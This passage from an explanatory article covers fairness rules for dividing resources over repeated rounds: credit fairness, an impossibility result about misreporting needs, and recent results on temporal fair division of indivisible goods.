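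A rule without memory, which favors the worst-off group in each round separately, gives the first two groups 1.5 units each per round in the first two rounds. In the third round it gives all three groups one unit each. The totals are 4, 4 and 1, even though every group asked for six units overall and contributed the same amount.

Under credit fairness, the third group earns a credit for each unit it lends. By the third round the others owe it two units, so it receives all three units available, and every group ends up with three in total. A group that uses only its own share owes nothing. Alice would therefore owe Bob nothing for what she did with her own resources before he joined.

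Simply equalising total use can be unfair in this setting. Zahedi and Freeman note that this can leave a group worse off than if it had kept its own resources. Their credit rule never makes a group worse off in this way. In a test with real data, it performed similarly to or better than other rules on a range of measures of fairness and efficiency.

Memory also gives people a reason to manipulate the record. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can at once be credit fair, avoid waste, treat groups the same regardless of their names, and ensure that nobody ever gains by misreporting their needs. Their rule guarantees only that a false report can't help a group in the current round. The learning experiments don't test this problem, because their simulated customers and applicants never tried to influence the record.

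### When a complete record is still not enough

Research on temporal fair division, which requires fairness after every round, usually assumes a complete record. A common standard allows one person to envy another only if removing one item from the other's share would end the envy. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (2026) describes a 2019 result by He and colleagues that no method can always maintain this standard if it doesn't know which goods are coming and can't reallocate earlier ones. An efficient algorithm can maintain it for two people if the upcoming goods are known.

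The difficulty depends on how varied the items are. Choi, Li and Teh (2026) show in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* that a simple rule that cycles through the people always meets the standard if there are at most two types of item, even if the future is unknown. With unlimited types, just deciding whether a suitable allocation exists is NP-hard. Taking turns is the best policy in the doughnut shop, which has only one type of item. Learning to be fair with many different goods could be much harder, even with a perfect memory.

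Choi and colleagues compare each person's share with their maximin share, which is the most they could be sure of getting if they divided the goods into one bundle per person and received the worst bundle. With n people, meeting the standard after every round guarantees each person only 1/n of their maximin share. It can't guarantee a larger fraction, even when everyone values the goods identically.

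Another option is to correct past allocations. Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints*, allow a limited number of earlier items to change hands and prove that this can resolve cycles of envy, in which each person prefers the next person's share. Reallocation can work for equipment or land but not for doughnuts people have already eaten. It also means taking back something a person has received, which a ratchet forbids.
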